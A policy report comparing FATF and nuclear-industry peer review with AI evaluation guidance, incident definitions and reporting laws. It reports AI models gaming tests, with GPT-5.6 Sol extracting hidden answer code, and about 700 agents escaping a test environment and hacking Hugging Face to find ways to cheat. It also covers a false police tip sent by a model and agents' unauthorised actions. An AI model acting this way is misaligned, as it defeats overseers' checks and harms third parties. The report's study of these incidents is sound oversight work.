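The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989, writes standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It has no founding treaty, and its recommendations are not legally binding. Teams of experts from other countries assess how well each country follows them. Three times a year, FATF publishes a "grey list" of countries that have agreed to fix serious weaknesses and a "black list" of those it considers most dangerous.

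The lists matter because banks in other countries act on them. Many countries require their banks to make extra checks on business with high-risk countries, and since 2024 British regulations have used FATF's lists directly to define which countries those are. A bank may conclude that the checks cost more than the business is worth and close the account. A listed country can therefore lose trade and investment even though FATF has imposed no penalty.

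Pakistan was on FATF's grey list from 2018 to 2022. In 2020 its parliament passed a series of laws to meet FATF's demands, and the country left the list after further reforms. Pakistan had a strong reason to comply because its banks and exporters depended on foreign banks.

The United States has less to fear from being listed than a small country does, because foreign banks lose little business by dropping a small country's customers, but few can afford to stop dealing with American ones. In 2016 FATF's assessors gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on identifying who really owns a company, but FATF put it on neither list. Congress did not pass a law requiring companies to report their owners until 2021, and in March 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies from reporting.

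FATF judges whether countries meet its standards, and other countries' laws and banks impose the penalties. An AI institute could publish a list of developers that fail a safety standard, but the list would have a similar effect only if customers, cloud companies or regulators acted on it.

### Nuclear power and INPO

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) comes closest to a safety agreement among companies. American power companies founded it in 1979, a few months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The accident damaged the whole industry's reputation, and every operator could see that a careless competitor might put it out of business too. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

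The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects each nuclear plant about every two years, using teams that include staff from other companies. It doesn't publish the grades it gives, but the industry's chief executives learn how their peers have done. An executive whose plant gets a bad grade has to face people who understand what it means and who would share the blame for an accident.

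Peer pressure was not enough at Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised its management for years without much result, and had no power to close the plant. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a damning letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left.

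Insurance also gives INPO some influence. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the power companies own, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. Private companies made this arrangement themselves, but they need insurance partly because NRC rules require plant owners to insure against the cost of cleaning up after an accident.

Federal law has strengthened the operators' interest in one another's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own liability insurance covers, the owners of all American reactors must help pay the rest, up to a fixed limit. Federal law also protects INPO's ability to report frankly. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold INPO reports from Freedom of Information Act requests because INPO had provided them voluntarily and would not normally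 make them public.

INPO's inspectors may well have improved safety in ways that a regulator could not, since they know the work and can speak openly to plant managers. But every plant also needed a federal licence. INPO's record is therefore good evidence for peer review backed by a regulator, but only weak evidence that peer review works without one.

### Whether safety pays for itself

Defenders of voluntary standards can reply that safety also benefits the firm that pays for it. A safer developer may win cautious customers, pay less for insurance and recover more easily when something goes wrong. If the public blames the whole industry for one company's accident, each company has a reason to help its rivals avoid one.

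These benefits can help even if they don't cover the whole cost of compliance. Suppose each developer gains an extra 1 whenever it follows the rule, perhaps from a lower insurance premium. Mutual compliance is now worth 4 to each developer instead of 3. The gain from breaking the rule falls from 2 to 1, and the loss from a breakdown rises from 2 to 3 a round. At d = 0.6, the required chance of detection falls from 0.67 to about 0.22. If the extra benefit is more than 2, the dilemma disappears because each developer does best by complying whatever the other does.

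The benefit of keeping a standard depends on what other people can see. A customer can tell within minutes whether a model writes good code, but not how carefully the developer tested it for dangerous abilities. Reputation is also a weak incentive when nobody can trace the harm to its source. Luckie and colleagues note that victims of forged-address attacks can rarely prove which network let the packets out, and that US law generally does not hold networks responsible for traffic that merely passes through them. Both make it hard to sue a network operator, so insurers have less reason to ask whether it filters out packets with forged addresses.

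Some companies even earn money from the problem. Luckie and colleagues heard that the US government had planned to require address filtering from its cloud providers, but dropped the plan when providers said it was too hard. Many of those providers also sell protection against the attacks that filtering would reduce. The researchers call this an anecdote, and the providers may have had a genuine technical objection.

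Shared blame best motivates companies to follow safety standards when there are few of them and the public sees them as one industry. Even then, a careless company bears only part of the damage. It also cannot lose more than it owns, so if a developer worth $10 billion causes $100 billion of harm, its shareholders lose at most $10 billion and other people bear the rest. The private benefits of following a standard therefore do more to prevent small, frequent failures than rare disasters.

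## Agreeing on how to evaluate frontier models

Customers, insurers and regulators can reward a careful developer only if they can compare its test results with those of other developers. But a model's score can depend heavily on how the evaluator runs the test, as two evaluations from 2026 show.

### The same model with different scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them. Its tasks are small turn-based games without instructions, so a model has to work out the goal of each game by playing it. The model plays through a harness, which is software that shows the model the game, carries out its moves and controls how much of its earlier work it can still see.

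ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-6 Astra's results on two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model saves. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense the record of play when it gets long. Astra's best score was 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter. Buntz (2026) reported both figures on 3 September in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

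| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Differences in reasoning effort explain little of the gap between the two headline scores. At maximum effort, changing only the harness changed the score by about 36 percentage points. Astra also scored higher on the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than on the Standard harness at maximum effort.

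OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings. At the time, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI argued that tests should use the settings its customers use. ARC Prize still considers a common harness the fairest way to compare companies' models, but now publishes both kinds of result.

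Both positions are reasonable, because comparing models under equal conditions and measuring what a product can do are different tasks. Scores become misleading when people mix the two. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra's like-for-like score was 62.7%, still a large improvement.

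The other case concerns cheating. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person takes) that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same type of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

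| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Each way of handling these attempts has a drawback. A model that steals the answer might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model did not do. Leaving such attempts out removes the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

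The choice also changes how the model compares with its rivals. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, both from Anthropic. At over 270 hours, it would be far ahead of Opus. METR considered none of the three numbers robust, and relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

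### The Network's guidance

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. The guide is for third-party evaluators, which are organisations that test models they did not develop. It covers tests that a computer can grade, often with another language model as the judge, and assumes that the evaluator will use existing benchmarks.

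The evaluator first writes down the purpose of the test, such as comparing several models or assessing the risk that criminals will use one for hacking. It then defines the "measurement construct", the ability it wants to measure. "Skill at hacking" is too vague, because finding a flaw in a program and writing code to exploit it are different skills. The Network advises evaluators to measure such components separately.

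A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A multiple-choice exam on computer security may mostly measure recall, and a model could pass it without being able to break into anything. The Network wants evaluators to explain why their tasks are relevant to the real activity and to state the limits of the test. Human scores on the same tasks can help in interpreting a model's score, since 10% may be poor on an easy test and excellent on a hard one.

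Evaluators should then look for a benchmark of suitable difficulty. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so highly that it no longer separates them. Contamination is another risk, because a model trained on the questions may score better than it would on new ones. Keeping the questions private reduces this risk. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a service NIST started in July 2026, in which outside experts can supply test data and NIST runs models on it without letting developers train on it.

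For comparisons, the Network separates how a model produces its answers from how the evaluator scores them. Scoring should always use the same criteria and graders. The conditions for producing answers, such as prompts and settings, may differ between models if the aim is to find the best each can do. On this view, ARC Prize can justify either harness, depending on what it wants to learn.

The most detailed advice is about elicitation. An evaluator who tries many prompts and reports the best score will usually overstate the model's ability, because that score is partly luck. Suppose the model would answer half of all possible questions correctly with any of 20 prompts. On a set of 50 questions, each prompt's score will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. If these variations are independent, the best of the 20 scores will average about 63%, although the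 same prompt would average 50% on new questions.

The Network therefore recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% of the total for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final result only. With 200 questions, that could mean 4 for exploration, 146 for tuning and 50 for the final test. This prevents the overstatement but makes the result less precise. For a score near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points with 50 final test questions, compared with 7 with all 200. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that a large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning.

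The number of attempts also matters. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the evaluator allows five attempts.

- The average result is 20%.
- The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.
- The chance that at least three of the five succeed is about 6%.

If a hacker can try repeatedly without being noticed, 67% is the relevant figure. A business that needs the model to work reliably would care more about the other figures. The Network leaves the choice of measure to the evaluator, who should pick one that fits the purpose and report it.

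Evaluators should keep complete logs of the model's inputs and outputs and how the judge scored the outputs. They should also record the model version, the company that hosted it, the settings and the exact version of the test code. A host can run a model in a way that weakens it, so two evaluators may get different scores for what they believe is the same model. In a separate paper on measurement, NIST noted that published performance reports often lack the details readers need to assess them.

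Finally, evaluators should look for faults while the test is running. They should read some transcripts themselves and may use software to scan the rest for cheating, refusals and signs that the model has noticed it is being tested. If a language model does the scanning or scoring, the evaluator should check a sample of its decisions against human judgements. The Network also recommends blocking internet access where possible, so that the model cannot look up the answers. However, it does not say how to score a model that cheats anyway, which is the problem METR faced.

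### What the guidance leaves out

The Network excluded much of what governments want to know about dangerous models:

- tests of AI agents, systems that use tools and take many steps towards a goal
- red-teaming, in which testers try to get around a model's safeguards
- propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help
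- assessments of expert-level work in specialised fields
- open-world evaluations, an emerging type of test
- how to build a new evaluation, and how to interpret the results.

ARC-AGI-3 and METR's time horizon are agent tests, so they fall outside the guidance's formal scope, although the Network says that many of the recommendations apply to agents too.

These omissions made agreement easier. The document builds on principles the members had already settled, listed in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* in February 2026. They include principles few evaluators would dispute, such as setting clear objectives and reporting enough detail for others to repeat the work. The same list left open what information evaluators should share and whether tests should start from a "risk model", an account of how an ability could lead to real harm.

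However, political disagreement doesn't explain every omission. Uplift studies need human volunteers, and agent tests still have unsolved technical problems. At the Network's meeting in December 2025, participants could not agree on how flexible a report template should be, a question with little obvious connection to national policy. The Network also had a practical reason to begin with automated tests, since it expects them to be among the first that new evaluators run.

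By July, individual members had offered answers to some of the open questions. According to the AI Security Institute, Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems, Canada's about what evaluators should disclose, and France's about what to prioritize when resources are limited. Each institute published under its own name, so the papers are not evidence that the other members agree. The Network plans further joint guidance, particularly on agents.

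Some of the July agreement also built on one member's work. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the draft NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft is voluntary and has three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's guidance follows the first two parts closely and adds more on elicitation. It has no equivalent of the third part, although it includes some advice on reporting.

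Even the American draft was open to dispute. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presented findings on how reliably AI agents perform. Reliability matters because two agents with the same average score can pose different risks. One may fail on the same few tasks every time, while the other fails unpredictably on any of them.

### Testing the same models together

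The Network's members have gone further in their joint tests than in their written guidance. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes the second test, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it. The third test, in July 2025, covered agents.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on that third exercise. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led tests on cybersecurity. For fraud and leaks, the institutes collected 158 tasks, mostly from public benchmarks, and ran them in English and eight other languages. They used two models as agents and two others as judges, and had people check the judges' decisions. They measured the share of tasks that the agent handled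 safely and how often a judge disagreed with the human reviewer.

The purpose was to improve the method, so the scores were secondary. The institutes ran into several problems before the tests began. There were few public benchmarks for agents, so they had to turn questions written for chatbots into instructions to act. In some benchmarks, a language model imitated the tools and could give a different response each time. The institutes replaced these imitations with hand-written tools, which made results easier to compare across languages. Translating the tools was harder than translating the tasks, because the institutes had to decide which parts of the code to translate.

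In June 2026 the Singaporean and Korean institutes published a follow-up, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), on leaks during ordinary office and personal tasks. They agreed on 12 tasks and the main scoring criteria, but each built its own test environment. The design resembles the IETF's requirement for two independent implementations, but its purpose was to learn whether a different environment would change the findings. None of the three agents was fully correct and fully safe across all the tasks. Agents often completed a task but opened information they did not need or sent it to the wrong person.

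Baek and colleagues used narrow yes-or-no criteria so that judges would have less to interpret. "No API keys were disclosed in any email" is easier to check than a rule against disclosing anything sensitive (an API key is a kind of password for software). Their review still found cases where the automated judges misread the criteria. Another problem was that the language models playing the human users sometimes switched roles with the agent.

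The two exercises also treated an incompetent agent differently. In the 2025 exercise, an agent could fail the safety test if it could not operate its tools in an ordinary task that carried a risk of leaks. In 2026 Baek and colleagues excluded a safety criterion if the agent never reached the step where a leak could happen. Suppose an agent handles five tasks safely, leaks data in one and breaks down in four. Its safety score is 50% if the breakdowns count as failures and 83% if the evaluator excludes them. Baek and colleagues recognised that exclusion could make a weak agent look safer than it was, so they tracked how often they excluded a criterion.

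### Why the Network changed its name

The Network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, at a San Diego meeting hosted by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it earlier that year, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. A related industry consortium dropped "safety" from its name in 2026.

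The British and American governments described the Network's work differently. The UK government presented it as a way to build public trust in AI so that more people would adopt it. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) said that CAISI took part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and would continue to advocate for US interests. The two governments could still endorse the same list of principles because technical advice, such as how to calculate a margin of error, is useful whether a government fears AI or mainly wants to sell it.

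The new name may also reflect a narrower ambition, but the Network's scope was already limited before the change. Before the Network's first meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) wrote in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that deciding how much risk is acceptable was "more normative than empirical" and best left outside the Network's scope. They did want the Network to seek agreement on what a developer's safety framework should contain, but it chose evaluation methods for its first guidance.

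American participation has also been uneven, which shows that governments can agree on a method without using it together. The United States attends the Network's meetings and contributed heavily to the written principles, but it is not on the published lists of participants in the second and third joint tests.

### Should standards bodies write the tests?

Roberts and Ziosi of Oxford argue that ISO, IEC and similar bodies should standardise "trailing-edge" matters, on which experts already largely agree, such as how a company should manage risk. AI institutes and industry groups would handle "leading-edge" matters, including detailed methods for testing the newest models. The formal standard would set out the process, and these groups would supply technical specifications that they could update more often.

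They give three reasons. An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop, depending on the schedule. Consensus is difficult when a question involves values. One of their interviewees noted that an AI system that followed a common American rule of thumb for detecting discrimination would be illegal to use in Britain. And some leading developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent from the committees, partly because AI models, unlike internet equipment, do not need shared standards to function.

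Benchmark saturation supports the argument about speed. OpenAI reported in late July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Five weeks later, Astra scored 62.7% on the same harness and almost 100% on the other harness. An ISO committee that started writing ARC-AGI-3 into a standard in July would finish in January 2028 at the earliest. OpenAI also claimed in its launch announcement that Astra had saturated two other benchmarks, scoring 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of very difficult mathematics, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark.

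European work has been slow as well. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write standards to support the AI Act, but they missed the original deadline of April 2025. Roberts and Ziosi expect that even the finished standards will need more detailed technical documents to go with them.

NIST has taken a similar approach in the United States, where it is trying to standardise the evaluation process without prescribing specific tests. It is preparing a "zero draft" on AI testing, which it plans to submit to private standards bodies as a starting point. Its outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing*, puts specific test methods in an appendix because they vary so much and some are immature. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that NIST also published a draft framework in August 2026 to help organisations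 design their own evaluations.

The Oxford argument has some weaknesses. Roberts and Ziosi studied fairness in language models and warned that their results might not apply to every part of advanced AI. Fairness is unusually contested, whereas people with very different values can agree on whether a model broke into a test server. The newer institutions can also be slow. The Network produced its first guidance 20 months after its launch, which is within ISO's normal range, although only seven of those months came after the San Diego meeting.

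A procedure can also last longer than the benchmark it uses. Evaluators will still need to hold back some questions for the final test after they stop using ARC-AGI-3. Rules like this could go into a formal standard fairly soon. Rules on cheating are less settled because models keep finding new ways to cheat, which a definition based on current exploits may not cover.

### Which parts behave like interoperability

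Shared terms, test software and log formats are the parts of evaluation most like an internet standard. Results recorded in an unusual format are harder for others to check or reuse, and the evaluator cannot easily analyse them with other people's tools. Inspect and Moonshot, two software packages that the Network mentions, already include many public benchmarks. As more institutes use the same package, each has more tests and results to draw on.

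Choosing a harness is like choosing between two competing video disc formats. Everyone gains from comparable scores, but OpenAI prefers a harness that suits its models, and a rival may prefer another. This conflict is easier to settle than a format war because ARC Prize can publish results from both harnesses. Doing so costs more, but nobody has to give up their preferred harness.

Developers don't always have an incentive to elicit a model's best performance. OpenAI wanted a high score on ARC-AGI-3, so it had good reason to look for settings that improved it. On a test of whether a model can help build a weapon, a high score may lead to costly safeguards or a delayed release. A developer might then try only a few prompts and report the low score that results. Outsiders would struggle to detect this without access to the model or the full logs, so the Network's advice to keep careful records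 helps only if someone independent can read them.

A shared danger threshold, the level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop, is the hardest thing to agree on. METR judged GPT-5.6 Sol against a threshold in OpenAI's own safety framework. Better measurement can show how close a model is to a threshold, but not where the threshold should be. Two governments could agree that a model has a one in a thousand chance each year of enabling a major attack and still disagree about whether to allow the model, perhaps because one expects to gain more from it. Even if they agreed, a developer that stopped would bear the losses, while most of the benefit would go to other people.

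A threshold would also make the test method more contentious. If developers had promised to halt any model with a time horizon above 50 hours, whether OpenAI had to halt GPT-5.6 Sol would depend on how METR scored cheating. The model would pass if METR counted cheating as failure, but not if it excluded the cheating attempts or counted them as successes. OpenAI would have a strong commercial reason to defend one scoring rule, and its competitors might have an equally strong reason to defend another.

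## Agreeing on what counts as an incident and who must be told

Evaluators can plan their tests, but incidents happen without warning, and often only the developer knows about them. Before others can learn from an incident, someone has to define what counts as one, record it in a form others can use, tell them about it, and investigate the cause.

Defining and recording incidents mostly requires agreement, as with the shared terms and log formats used in evaluation. Developers have more reason to resist reporting an incident, because they take on embarrassment and legal risk mostly for other people's benefit. They may welcome an investigation even less, since it could show that they were careless.

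There are exceptions. A definition becomes contentious once a law uses it to decide who must report, and a carefully kept record may later help a plaintiff. A developer may also be glad to report a problem that it needs a government's help to fix.

### What counts as a control incident

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents that happen while a developer is training or testing AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026), this is the most detailed federal guidance so far on securing the closed environments in which developers test models.

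NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) introduces the term "SI control incident", where SI is the government's new name for AI. An event has to meet three conditions:

1. One or more AI agents take significant actions.
2. Neither the operator nor an attacker instructed them to do so.
3. The actions compromise a rule or safeguard that the operator set to limit the task or to keep people in control.

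An event can count as an incident without harming anyone outside the company. An agent that makes a payment without permission can cause a control incident even if no computer has been hacked.

In a traditional cybersecurity incident, a computer system is the target. CISA took a similar view of AI in an earlier exercise with more than 50 experts. According to SecurityWeek, the exercise covered events that endangered an AI system, connected systems or the information stored on them. In a control incident, the AI system causes the incident. Cybersecurity laws usually require the attacked organisation to report, but the organisation that knows most about a control incident may be the one whose agent carried out the attack.

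The second condition excludes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga criticised this exclusion in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. His company sells protection against such attacks, but his criticism is fair, because the victim suffers the same damage whether or not an attacker was involved. Finding out may also take weeks, and a developer that waits for the answer will report late.

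A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. This definition is much vaguer than that of a control incident. An engineer who finds an unlocked route to the internet in a test environment could call it a near miss, or an ordinary fault if no agent had tried to use it. The agencies advise each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and leave further work on scoring for later. Until there is an agreed scale, outsiders will learn little about which developer is safer by comparing their counts of near misses.

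### Ten practices in five phases

| Phase | What the organisation should do |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Put technical controls in place. 2. Get staff and management ready to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected activity. 4. Check that the monitoring works and that agents cannot interfere with it. |
| Respond | 5. Keep and analyse the evidence. 6. Stop the activity. |
| Recover | 7. Confirm that containment works before restarting. |
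| Report | 8. Work with those affected. 9. Notify the government. 10. Inform the public. |

Much of the advice on containment adapts ordinary computer security. Organisations should give agents only the access a task requires, keep them off outside networks where possible, and be able to stop them quickly. The agencies also want senior leaders to accept the risk before a run starts or resumes. After an incident, the organisation should keep the model and logs as evidence. It can then replay the agent's steps to see whether its improved controls would have caught them.

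A developer has its own reasons to adopt most of the first seven practices, since an agent that ignores its limits may damage the developer's systems or ruin a training run. The developer will still be tempted to cut corners, because a shutdown delays its work. The last three practices mainly help other people.

According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, developers should notify every party whose systems an agent compromised, including those it only passed through on the way to its target. They should meet their legal reporting duties first, then voluntarily send further details of incidents and near misses to CAISSI and an NSA centre. These voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why. The Vanguard adds that, where appropriate, the agencies want developers to tell the public as early as feasible.

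The National Law Review article predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a developer behaved reasonably, and that the new definitions will appear in contracts and insurance forms. If so, a developer that ignored the practices might have trouble defending itself after an accident. This forecast comes from a law firm that advises companies on such risks, and the agencies state that the document is not legal guidance.

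### A common record

More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that they wanted common formats for documenting incidents and consistent terms for classifying them. NIST is considering a two-part update to its main incident guide, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and the other would cover misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions.

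The OECD already has an international form for reporting AI incidents, the common reporting framework it published in February 2025. The framework has 29 criteria, such as when the event happened, how severe it was and what kind of harm it caused, but only some are mandatory. The OECD based the list partly on a public database of AI incidents and a portal for product recalls, so it covers incidents ranging from a faulty chatbot to a car crash.

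The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system has led, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard".

Suppose an agent leaves its test environment and reaches another company's server, but the company blocks it before it reads or changes anything. This is a control incident under the American definition but probably a hazard under the OECD's. If a hospital's AI system recommends the wrong dose and a patient falls ill, the OECD would call that an incident, but it is not a control incident because the system did not break any limit its operator had set.

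Countries can exchange records without choosing between these definitions. They can use a form with separate fields for whether anyone was harmed, whether the agent broke a limit and whether someone instructed it to. Each country can then count the events that meet its own definition.

The number of incidents depends heavily on how an incident is defined. The TechRadar article reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, while its author's tally was probably over 80. Without a shared rule for when several related actions count as one incident, both numbers are hard to interpret.

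At an online meeting of leaders on 28 October 2026, Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong suggested a small pilot in which willing countries and other parties would report AI incidents to one another. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, participants would first agree on incident categories and what information to share, then work out how to exchange it securely. Wong wanted the pilot to include failures and near misses that existing laws do not cover. He also pointed out that most information about frontier models comes from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models see failures too.

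No arrangement commits anyone to fill in the OECD's detailed form, but its list would be a natural starting point for Wong's pilot, which would have participants and still needs a form. CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* quotes Wong as saying that participation "can remain voluntary". That should make the pilot easy to start, but it would also let participants leave out especially embarrassing incidents.

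### Why a developer might keep quiet

Suppose a developer has had a near miss. Reporting it would cost $10 million in lost business and legal fees, while keeping quiet would cost $40 million if the story came out later. Reporting is therefore cheaper on average only if the chance of exposure is above 25%.

Some incidents are much more likely to be exposed than others. If an agent has broken into another company's computers, the victim may notice and trace the attack. If the developer's own controls stopped the agent, outsiders will probably never hear of it unless an employee tells them. A purely voluntary system will therefore tend to leave out the near misses that developers catch themselves, even though these could be very useful to others because they show which controls worked.

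Developers can also be slow to learn of an incident or to tell the victims. According to the TechRadar article, a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by Gemini. A legal deadline might have shortened OpenAI's delay, depending on when the company learned of the breach. It would have done little about the false tip, because Anthropic could not report it before detecting it.

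### What the statutes require

No US federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The Vanguard reports that a Senate bill would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents. California and the European Union already have reporting duties for frontier models, and New York's will take effect on 1 January 2027.

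The EU AI Act's incident-reporting duty applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. A voluntary Code of Practice adds the detail. Providers that do not sign it must still comply with the Act and show how they do so.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Death or bodily injury caused by loss of control or by unauthorised access to a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases in which a model deceives its developer | Largely the same as California's, after amendments in 2026 | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment |
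| **Deadline** | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days in the Code, depending on the incident |
| **Recipient** | Governor's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
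| **Confidentiality** | Exempt from public records requests, but the state may pass reports to other agencies | Appears to follow California's approach | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

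The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy. California law defines a "catastrophic risk" roughly as a risk that a frontier model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of a specified kind. The deception trigger applies only if the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It does not apply if the developer was running a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

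Apart from the deception trigger, these laws mainly require a report after serious harm has happened. The Code calls for data on near misses only in a report on a serious incident that may be connected to them.

The penalties differ widely. In the example above, reporting is worthwhile if the chance of exposure is above 25%. Adding a $1 million fine to the cost of exposure lowers that threshold to 24.4%. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, which would lower the threshold to 1.6%, though authorities may impose much less than the maximum. In California, every frontier developer has to report, but the penalty applies only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

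Legal protection encourages reporting by making it cheaper. If confidentiality cut the developer's cost of reporting from $10 million to $4 million, reporting would be worthwhile at a 10% chance of exposure, even without a fine. California provides some of this protection by exempting incident reports from its Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot obtain them through a public records request. The exemption does not bar the state from acting on the reports it receives.

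California also lets members of the public report a possible critical safety incident through the same channel as developers (California Governor's Office, 2025). This helps when the victim learns of the incident before the developer does.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face was the first to disclose the intrusion, on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the agents had been looking for secret information that would help them cheat on the test.

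If all three reporting duties had applied and the reporting periods had started on 20 July, New York's deadline would have been 23 July and California's 4 August. The Code gives its signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so its deadline would have been 25 July.

California never received a mandatory report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The agents had escaped their developer's control, but under the law that counts only if someone dies or is injured, and no deaths or injuries are known. Nor has anyone reported damage anywhere near $1 billion.

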